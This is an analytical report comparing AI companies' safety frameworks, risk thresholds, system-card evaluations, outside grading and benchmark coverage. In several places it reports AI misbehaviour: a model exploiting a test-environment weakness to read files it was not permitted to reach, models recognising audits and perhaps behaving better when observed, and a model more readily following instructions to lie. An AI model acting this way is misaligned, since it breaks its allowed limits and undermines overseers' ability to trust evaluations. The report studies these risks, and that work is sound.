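Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's automation requirements overlap, but a model could meet either one without meeting the other. If a model could do all of a company's research at four times the cost of its staff, it would meet Anthropic's requirement but probably not Google DeepMind's. If it could do all the work on capabilities at the usual cost but couldn't replace the safety researchers, it would meet Google DeepMind's requirement but not Anthropic's. This assumes that "any team" in Google DeepMind's requirement means every team. If it means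 at least one team, the requirement is far easier to meet.

OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold measure speed against different baselines. OpenAI's level is five times the 2024 pace of progress, while Anthropic's is twice the fastest pace it has sustained without significant help from AI. OpenAI's level looks narrower, but the order would reverse if Anthropic's baseline were more than two and a half times OpenAI's. Google DeepMind doesn't give a number, so its level can't be compared with the other two on speed.

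The companies also differ on what counts as evidence. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based partly on what it expected from future models. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires that a model has already sped up progress. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies agreed on the facts.

Some relations in this group run in one direction. A model that could replace every researcher at Anthropic could almost certainly do the work of a mid-career engineer, so Anthropic's automation requirement is narrower on capability than OpenAI's High threshold. Proof that a model meets Anthropic's requirement would be strong evidence that it also meets OpenAI's, but proof that it falls short of Anthropic's would reveal little about whether it meets OpenAI's.

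OpenAI places self-improvement under loss of control in its legal framework. A crosswalk of that document has to follow this arrangement, but self-improvement isn't a kind of loss of control in general, because people could automate AI research and still be able to direct and shut down the models. In a comparison across companies, it is better to link the two categories as "related" in the SKOS sense and note that one may cause the other.

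### Whether two people would agree

Many of these judgements depend on how the analyst reads a few words, such as "any team" or "medium resourced". A second analyst might read them differently, so it is worth measuring how often two people independently reach the same answer.

Suppose two coders each judge whether the same 100 pairs of categories match. They will sometimes agree by luck, so the percentage of pairs on which they agree exaggerates their consistency. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this.

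| | Coder B: match | Coder B: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: match | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: no match | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder says "match" 30 per cent of the time. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say "match" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the pairs and "no match" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58.

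Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.52 is "moderate" agreement, which is much less reassuring than 80 per cent.

The correction matters especially for crosswalks, where most pairs are unrelated. Suppose both coders find a match in only 2 pairs, both find none in 90, and each finds a match in 4 pairs where the other doesn't. They now agree on 92 per cent of pairs, but kappa falls to about 0.29. Nearly all their agreement is about obvious non-matches, and they disagree on 8 of the 10 pairs that at least one of them called a match.

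When coders choose among five relations instead of two answers, weighted kappa can penalize some disagreements more than others. For example, confusing "equal" with "narrower" is a smaller mistake than confusing "equal" with "unrelated". Neither weighted nor unweighted kappa can show that the coders are right, because two coders who make the same jingle error will agree.

Saeri and colleagues measured agreement on 500 passages from company documents. For judgments of whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of human coders and from 0.64 to 0.88 between the language model and a human.

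Deciding which of MIT's 24 risks a passage concerned was harder. A passage can have several labels, so the researchers used a different measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one coder picks privacy and fraud and the other picks privacy and discrimination, the score is one third. Pairs of human coders averaged between 0.48 and 0.64, and pairs of the model and a human averaged between 0.51 and 0.76.

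These figures provide some of the missing evidence on how consistently people use the MIT list. People coding company documents with it agree moderately well, but not nearly well enough to treat one person's coding as fact. The model's higher scores show that it agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other, but not that it understands the categories better.

### Mapping documents with language models

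A language model can classify more documents than most teams could read. CSET and MIT researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six AI governance documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to map more than 950 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws and policies, to MIT's 24 risks and several other lists.

In the early results, the most covered risks were governance failure, security weaknesses in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare and rights, risks from interacting AI agents, and the devaluation of human effort.

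Six documents are a small sample for choosing a coder. With 24 risks per document, each reviewer makes 144 judgements, and errors within the same document are likely to be correlated. After the project had grown to more than 1,000 documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still described a systematic validation study as ongoing and relied on spot checks to find misclassifications.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* found that "governance failure" was among the most covered risks, but warned that the model's understanding of the category was not correct enough to support that finding. The category concerns rules and oversight that fail to keep up with AI, whereas nearly every law in the archive sets up some kind of governance. The project also found that the model tended to credit documents with too much coverage when they contained governance-related language, which seems to be a jingle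 error on a very large scale.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 684 US federal documents, has a rule against this error. It counts a description of governance structures as governance failure only if the document explicitly describes how those structures might fail. Governance failure was still the second most common category, found in 267 documents, behind security weaknesses in 332. The rule may not have fully removed the error, or federal documents may discuss governance failures more often than expected.

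The low counts are more dependable, because the coder tends to overstate coverage. Hung and colleagues found no document that mentioned AI welfare and only nine that mentioned risks from interacting agents, so federal AI documents probably do neglect both subjects.

Labeling errors can also occur after the coding is finished. In an appendix to the same study, the definitions of two categories appear to be swapped. The text under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" describes cyber weapons and weapons of mass harm, and the text under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" describes fraud and blackmail. The appendix reports 160 documents for the first heading and 112 for the second, so readers would draw opposite conclusions about which danger gets more attention depending on whether they trust the headings or the definitions.

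Models can also compare two documents directly. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five models compare a UK research agenda with nine other policy documents. The models rated each pair on 15 subjects, from 0 for mostly different to 5 for nearly identical. The choice of model substantially changed the scores. Three human experts also scored two of the pairs. They mostly agreed closely with each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average.

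This test probably understates the problem. A single model had already extracted and sorted the contents of each document, so all five models worked from the same material and the test couldn't capture any disagreement about that step. The experts also saw summaries and comparisons from the automated process, which may have brought their answers closer together. But the five models were well behind the best available in late 2026, and stronger models might do better.

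The scale is a poor fit for a crosswalk. A score of 3 means partial overlap, but it doesn't show which document is broader or where they differ. Semitsu and colleagues also assign 0 whenever either document has nothing on a subject. A policy that omits a subject therefore gets the same score as one that treats it completely differently, a distinction the crosswalk has to record.

### One person's scores

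At the other extreme, the single-author forum essay *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 governance instruments, including laws, declarations and company policies, against 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 means the instrument doesn't address the risk, 1 means it mentions the risk, 2 means it includes some measures against it, and 3 means it adds enforcement. The 609 scores average 0.64.

One careful coder can apply the same interpretation throughout, and the author published the scores with excerpts and reasoning so that others can challenge them. But without a second coder, nobody can measure agreement, and readers can't tell which scores another person would change.

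Small differences in the results are therefore hard to trust. Anthropic's policy averages 2.3 on security and conflict, and OpenAI's averages 2.0. The 29 kinds of risk fall into eight groups, so a typical group has three or four. Changing one score by one point would move a group's average by about 0.3, enough to close the gap between the two companies. The broad finding that most instruments have few concrete measures against most risks would still hold after many such changes.

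The scale also combines how well an instrument covers a risk with whether anyone can enforce it. A company could describe its safeguards in great detail and still score no more than 2, because its policy is voluntary. Separate columns for coverage and enforcement would avoid this.

A small team could get much of the benefit of independent coding by having two people separately code only a sample of pairs, including plenty of difficult ones, and calculate kappa before discussing their answers. If they disagreed often about one field, such as the actor, they could clarify the rule for that field and try again on new pairs. For pairs they still couldn't settle, the table should show the relation each person chose and the words in the definitions that caused the dispute.

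## Checking whether a listed risk is actually tested

Two companies can share a well-defined risk category although only one of them has ever run a test for it. A five-step scale records how far a company has gone with each risk:

1. Listed: the company names the risk in a current document.
2. Given a threshold: the company states a level at which it will respond differently.
3. Tested: someone has run an evaluation that bears on the threat model.
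4. Result published: readers can see what happened, in enough detail to compare it with the threshold.
5. Checked by outsiders: people who don't work for the company have run their own tests or examined its evidence.

Companies often skip steps. For example, Anthropic tests for cyberattacks but has no threshold for them in its Responsible Scaling Policy. An analyst should therefore record five separate answers for each risk, because a total such as "three out of five" wouldn't show which steps are missing.

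The third step is the easiest to get wrong. A chemistry exam measures what a model knows, but a threshold for chemical weapons usually concerns how much the model helps a person who lacks that knowledge. An exam result is some evidence about the threat, but a trial with people tests it much more directly.

Checks at the last step vary widely in how independent they are. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own, including one on open-ended research and one on training a small language model efficiently. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.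 This counts as an outside check, but it is weaker than an audit in which the auditor chooses the evidence and controls the wording.

The scale says nothing about whether a test is any good, so each published result needs a note on how much it can show.

### Anthropic's system cards

The table applies the scale to Anthropic, using its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and, where marked, the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. "Policy" means the Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4. "Partly" in the last column means Anthropic reports using outside testers in that area, but those testers have not necessarily published their own findings.

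| Risk | Listed | Threshold | Tests | Published result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Policy | Yes | Tests run by people; automated biology tests | Model has the relevant capability | Partly |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Policy | Yes | Trials with expert teams; automated biology tests | Below the threshold (also 5.2) | Partly |
| Automated AI research | Policy | Yes | CoBench; internal measures of research speed; capability trends | Below the threshold (also 5.2, with uncertainty) | METR |
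| Automated research in energy, robotics and weapons | Policy, as examples | Shared with AI research | None against the threshold | None | None |
| Misaligned AI systems | Policy | Yes | Automated behavioural audit; MASK; SHADE-Arena; LinuxArena | Risk "low", previously "very low" | UK AI Security Institute (5.2) |
| Cyberattacks | Compliance framework | None in the policy | ExploitBench; OSS-Fuzz; Firefox 147; ExploitGym | Strongest cyber abilities of any Anthropic release at the time | Partly |
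| Harmful manipulation | Compliance framework | Tiers in that framework | Simulated influence campaign | Inconclusive | Partly |

Even when a cell is filled, much can remain uncertain. For novel weapons, Anthropic ran a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding research tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of the card, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier model Claude Opus 5.5. In both of the trial's scenarios, most participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours available. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

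These numbers support different conclusions, and it's unclear which should count. The threshold is whether a model can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. The low feasibility scores bear more directly on that than the three weeks of work saved, because a model could save that time by reading papers quickly, without having a specialist's judgement. The time estimates are also guesses about what people could have done unaided, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams who worked without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it.

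The threshold has also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that it used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give relevant actors significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The same evidence might have met the old wording, although the old threshold also required a much deadlier weapon. A cell that reads "below the threshold" should therefore include the version of the threshold as well as the test result.

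Some of the evidence about misaligned systems came from unplanned incidents. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. An analyst should record such incidents alongside the evaluations, since they can show a propensity that nobody had designed a test for.

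The behavioural audit has a different weakness, because models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during audit conversations and had a judge score how far the model treated the situation as a test. In 43 per cent of the conversations, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, the score was high enough to mean that this recognition had influenced something the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. The table can truthfully show a published result, but that result may not describe how the model behaves in ordinary use.

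### Automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research names AI research, energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company evaluates only AI research. It says in its policy that it chose this field because AI research probably suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess, and because faster AI research could quickly bring about all the other dangers.

These are good reasons to test AI research first. If models will automate that field before any other, testing it gives an early warning for the rest. But it gives no early warning if models automate another field first. For instance, tests of AI research alone would miss a company that combined a general model with specialised design software and greatly sped up weapons development while its AI researchers still did most of their own work.

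Anthropic does have evidence on robotics, one of the untested fields. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" and three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch. It presents these results to customers as achievements, without the comparison to the work of a large team of robotics researchers that the threshold would require. The results therefore don't fill the robotics cell, but they suggest that Anthropic wouldn't have to start from nothing to fill it.

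Testing is difficult even for AI research. Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated, according to The Next Web, so they no longer register improvements. There are also two ways to reach the threshold, and each needs different evidence. For the first, Anthropic has to judge whether a model could replace all its researchers and engineers. On an Anthropic test relevant to this judgement, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The second is about the speed of progress across the company, which no test of a single model can measure.

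In its card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. In early November, METR published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. Mowshowitz summarises its estimate as an acceleration of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3 times. Within days, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, but told investors that the company had. Mowshowitz disputes the judgement about Mythos 5.2.

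Someone who read only the Mythos 5.2 card would record "tested, below the threshold", while someone who read only the filing would record "threshold met". The best entry gives each route its own line. For replacing researchers, Anthropic's published judgement and METR's outside check broadly agree. On 23 September, before finishing its larger assessment, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. For the pace of progress, the main evidence is Anthropic's own records and METR's analysis of them, and the tests in the system card are secondary.

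### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a separate chapter on them. The four capability evaluations in the table measure how well the model finds and exploits software weaknesses. Other tests check whether Anthropic's safeguards block dangerous requests and how easily people can bypass the safeguards.

Anthropic also acts on the results. Because the new model was better at cyber tasks, Anthropic chose safeguards for Fable 5.1 with a wider safety margin, even though they block some harmless requests. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. But the policy doesn't set a level in advance at which Anthropic must take these steps. Anthropic decides how to respond after seeing the results, so outsiders can't check whether it kept to a limit.

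OpenAI has such levels, and on 1 September, after a preliminary warning in August, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical one. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks that use them, without a human directing each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions in response.

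An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos, seems to have had similar abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that it found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. This seems close to one of the routes to OpenAI's Critical level, but confirming that would require knowing how well defended the systems were. If the two models are comparable, this ability crossed a formal threshold at OpenAI, while Anthropic had no threshold for it.

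Anthropic would look careless about cyberattacks if we compared only the two companies' thresholds. Comparing only their tests would make Anthropic and OpenAI look alike, even though OpenAI had committed to a particular level before it built the model.

The published scores don't help much in judging which model is more dangerous. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which Anthropic also uses. A shared test makes comparison easier, provided that both companies give their models the same tools and time. But if two models both score 100 per cent, the test can't show whether one is far better at attacking real systems.

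A card can also change after publication, so two people who check it a month apart could correctly fill in different cells. OpenAI (2026) updated its card for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September to note that some alignment evaluations had changed, and put results from the new versions in an appendix. A week later, it added another appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

### What outside graders have found

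One large assessment examines what companies commit to, which mainly concerns the first two steps of the scale. Another starts from the opposite end and tries to grade what companies do.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 judgements. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

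The median score for identifying risks was 16 per cent. This score covers how a framework classifies known risks, how the company will look for unknown ones, and how it works out how a model could lead to harm. Most companies scored close to zero on the search for unknown risks. They named familiar categories, such as CBRN and cyberattacks, but didn't commit to any process for finding others.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a framework would score if it matched the highest-scoring company on every criterion. For example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero, so the combined framework gets 75 per cent on that criterion. It scores 54 per cent overall and 47 per cent on identifying risks. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but they would still miss about half the available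 points.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is demanding, that some of the low scores may reflect a young field, and that their scores involve judgement. A larger limit is that they scored written commitments without checking whether or how well companies carry them out. A company can promise a thorough search for unknown risks and do very little, or it can search without promising to. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, for instance, has a section on concerning or surprising behaviour that the model starts on its own. Several companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also rewritten their frameworks since then.

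The *AI Safety Index* covers more of the scale. Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Three of the areas matter most for testing:

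| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade covers tests that companies have run, not ones they have promised. It includes evaluations of dangerous capabilities, how hard the company tried to draw those capabilities out, trials that measure how much a model helps people, outside testing, independent review, and rewards for people who find weaknesses. Five of the nine companies score lower on risk assessment than on their written framework, and only Google DeepMind scores higher. The differences are mostly a single notch, too small to prove much about any one company, but they are consistent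 with the suspicion that listing a risk is easier than testing for it.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both fail on risk assessment but earn a C- for current harms, a grade that depends partly on public safety benchmarks that anyone can run. Outsiders can test how a chatbot handles harmful requests without the company's help, but it is much harder for them to measure whether a model would help a weapons programme. If a company doesn't test for that risk itself, it is likely to go unmeasured.

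The institute finds "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including no data on AI research, and no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The missing procedure is notable because xAI's 2025 framework had one of the most measurable limits in the industry, a rate of dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark. This kind of limit combines the second and third steps, since the threshold is defined as a score on the test. But if exceeding the limit has no effect on release, the company is only reporting a score.

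Anthropic also runs MASK, but its policy sets no limit on the score. The company reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and more often follows instructions to lie when little harm seems likely. Anthropic therefore uses the benchmark to describe the model's general character, while another company uses it for a threshold.

The institute credits Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks and models threats, and notes provisions on loss of control, which Meta's February 2025 framework did not cover. It credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework. Google DeepMind has gone further than most on manipulation by setting an exploratory threshold and publishing trials with people, whereas OpenAI prefers to rely on monitoring after release.

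The index grades whole areas, so readers can't tell from a grade which risks a company tested. A C+ might mean adequate tests for everything, or excellent tests for biology and none for manipulation. Each expert could weigh the evidence differently, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. In another area, information sharing, companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey. The evidence predates GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2. The index is most useful for deciding which companies to examine first, and an analyst still has to read their system cards to fill in the cells.

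### Tests for risks that no threshold covers

Much of what companies test has no threshold in their voluntary frameworks. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports on how the model handles conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It also measures political even-handedness, and it measures social bias with an established benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its standard safety tests for new models would include emotional reliance, roughly an attachment to a chatbot that harms a person's relationships or wellbeing.

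Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no threshold for any of these subjects, though NVIDIA's framework lists unlawful discrimination. The omission is understandable, since the frameworks concern sudden disasters that could kill thousands, and these harms mostly affect people one at a time. The harms are still serious, and the Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and other companies over deaths in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged or affirmed a user's self-harm.

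Without a threshold, it's hard to say what a bad result would lead to. If the next model handled conversations about self-harm noticeably worse, Anthropic might delay it, add safeguards or release it anyway, and its policy doesn't specify which. The European code is slightly more useful to outsiders because it names public mental health and discrimination among the risks companies should consider. An analyst can record these subjects as "tested, no threshold" and note any law that covers them.

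Model welfare is an unusual entry because the possible victim is the model, so it fits none of the usual columns for who causes harm to whom. Anthropic devotes a chapter to whether Mythos 5.1 might have interests, using automated interviews, choices between tasks, and signs of distress during training and use. The model may give positive answers in the interviews only because Anthropic trained it to, a problem the model itself often mentions. Anthropic has published results, but nobody knows whether the model has any welfare or, if it does, how well these methods measure it.

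Anthropic's card may make the industry look better than it is. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Anka Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 sources that evaluated models after release. They looked for evidence on social impacts such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and working conditions, and interviewed developers about their choices. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously.

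Outsiders can't fill every gap, though. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy the training used or what it paid the people who filtered disturbing material. In the interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help sell the product or a regulator requires them. Anthropic's September card fits this pattern fairly well, with detailed results on bias and a short passage on the treatment of crowd workers, but no section on energy use or emissions.

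Reuel and colleagues measured reporting, so their results can't show how much testing developers did. A developer that tracks its emissions but publishes nothing looks the same in their data as one that has never measured them. Their results are also averaged across many developers, and may not accurately describe the few that publish 200-page cards.

### Evaluations that companies keep private

Companies run many evaluations they never publish, so they can reply that a blank cell proves very little. Anthropic gave METR Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 benchmarks, but the system card's contents list names only several dozen evaluations. OpenAI had evidence about Astra's cyber abilities before it published a card for the model. In its August risk report, Anthropic discussed an internal model that it had tested but not released.

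Companies can have good reasons for secrecy. Detailed results on biological weapons could show an attacker which approaches work, and a company that publishes its test questions may find them in the training data of later models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November assessment of research speed, on the grounds that publication could accelerate other developers. That reason is harder for outsiders to judge, because the redaction protects both the public and Anthropic's commercial position.

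The scale can cover all these cases if the third step has three answers: tested, not tested, and no published test. An analyst should use "not tested" only when the company has said so, as Anthropic has for energy, robotics and weapons research. Most blanks should read "no published test". If no company has published a test for a risk, the analyst should say exactly that, because readers can check it. Saying that nobody tests for the risk would usually be a guess.

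Private evaluations also change the order of the steps, since outsiders can check a result that hasn't been fully published. METR, for example, checked a result using internal evidence on research speed that the public can't see. This may be the best arrangement available for some dangerous subjects. Its value depends on who the outsiders are, what they saw, and whether they can publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

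Anthropic's policy says outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, must receive risk reports with almost nothing removed, and must be free to publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They must also say whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. But the policy requires such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The wording doesn't make clear whether Anthropic's November statement to investors is enough to make the next review compulsory. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review even when the policy doesn't require one. It had not done so when The Next Web reported on the August risk report.

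Companies may test for a risk privately, so the lack of a published test doesn't prove that nobody measures it. A private test may help the company make a good decision, but it gives regulators, customers and rival developers no evidence that the decision was good. Companies could provide much of that evidence without publishing anything dangerous. They could name the risk, say when they tested for it and who ran the test, and state whether the result changed what they did. Anthropic already promises something similar for its risk reports, where it discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. If companies did the same for evaluations, many cells would change from "no published test" to "tested, details withheld", which is much easier to follow up.

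## Counting what public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks are easier to survey than companies' private tests because anyone can download the questions. To count what the benchmarks cover, a researcher collects the questions, labels each one with the risks it tests, and works out each risk's share of the total.

A risk category's share of coverage depends on whether we count questions or benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark has 900 questions on social bias, another has 90 on hacking, and a third has 10 on biological weapons. Bias then has 90 per cent of the questions but only a third of the benchmarks. Neither figure measures the quality of the benchmarks.

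### Six benchmarks and 22 labels

In *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues counted questions to see how well common benchmarks cover the European code of practice. They read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks the companies used. They excluded tests of pure coding or mathematical accuracy and chose five benchmarks whose questions might bear on the code's risks. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test that didn't appear in the documentation.

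| Benchmark | Subject | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult tasks of many kinds | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | 790 |

The total is 194,955 questions, and MMLU and BBQ supply 89 per cent of them.

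The labels came from the code, which lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities for companies to consider, including offensive cyber capabilities, evading human oversight and a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact). A question could receive several labels.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. They had experts label 597 questions by hand, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and compared three models with the experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them most closely, with a kappa of 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities.

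The agreement is good overall, but the sample is far too small to check rare labels. The model labelled only 17 questions in the entire collection as being about CBRN capabilities. If that number is right, the experts' sample had about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. The high kappa is therefore almost no evidence of how reliably the model recognises CBRN questions.

One common label also looks doubtful. The model labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. It also gave 1,852 questions the hallucination label and 1,855 the label for unreliable performance, so it may have applied all three to nearly the same questions. It's hard to see why three quarters of a set of difficult expert questions would test harmful use, yet Prandi and colleagues praise the exam as the only one of the six benchmarks that meaningfully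 does so.

This label's share of the questions depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. It applies to just under 1 per cent of all the questions. Prandi and colleagues also report averages that give each benchmark equal weight, which raises the share to 12 per cent because the label covers 74 per cent of one benchmark and none of the other five.

### Where the 88 per cent comes from

The code has no table linking its four specified risks to the 22 labels. Prandi and colleagues' experts made one by working out how particular capabilities and propensities could combine to cause each kind of harm. They then added up the labels under each risk and divided by the number of questions.

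The last two columns of the table below are recalculated from the paper's figures, using only the labels closest to each risk. For the first three risks, these are manipulation, CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. For loss of control, they are all of its labels except general misalignment.

| Risk | Labels counted | Published share | Closest labels only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 | 0.33% |
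| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 | 0.01% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 | 0.02% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 | 0.02% |

The published figure for manipulation makes it look like the one risk that benchmarks cover thoroughly. (The paper's own numbers give 88.1 per cent, a trivial difference.) But the total includes 104,640 labels for hallucination and 56,249 for discriminatory bias. Without those two:

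171,846 − 104,640 − 56,249 = 10,957

10,957 / 194,955 ≈ 5.6%

Most of the remaining labels are weak evidence too. Of the 10,957 labels, 9,502 are for processing several kinds of media. Prandi and colleagues call this number highly misleading, because most of the questions only describe something visual in text. Removing them leaves 1,455 labels, or 0.7 per cent. Of these, 813 are for misalignment, and most of those questions test knowledge of ethical theories. The other 642 are for the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

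Honest mistakes don't meet the code's definition of manipulation, which requires *strategic* distortion, though there is a case for counting hallucination there because a model that states falsehoods as fact could mislead many people. The largest group of hallucination labels, 88,648, comes from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, so an exam question about anatomy can add to the coverage of election interference.

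Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that the 88 per cent is due almost entirely to hallucination and bias, and they criticise the MMLU questions for failing to distinguish ignorance from invention. They conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping, which is a narrower claim than the label in their table. Quoting the table without this explanation could therefore mislead readers about what the benchmarks cover.

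The other three figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. General misalignment accounts for 813 of the 844 labels for loss of control. Lawlessness, a tendency to suggest or help with illegal acts, counts towards both cyber offence and CBRN. The doubtful label from Humanity's Last Exam makes up more than half of the CBRN total. When only the closest labels are counted, manipulation still comes first, but CBRN falls from second to last, and all four risks are below 0.5 per cent.

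These percentages can count the same question more than once. A question with labels for both hallucination and bias counts twice towards manipulation, so a risk's total could in principle exceed 100 per cent. The recalculated 5.6 per cent is therefore the largest share of questions that the remaining labels could cover.

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, but according to Prandi and colleagues, it reports results on MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA. Counting those scores makes OpenAI appear to cover extensively a risk that it is still working out how to assess. The count also excludes the evaluations that address manipulation most directly, Google DeepMind's trials with people and Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns, because neither is among the six benchmarks.

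### What the zeros mean

Five labels received no questions. Three are capabilities central to loss of control: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. The other two are propensities: colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them. The zeros are believable despite the small validation sample, because fixed questions about facts, reasoning and bias are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

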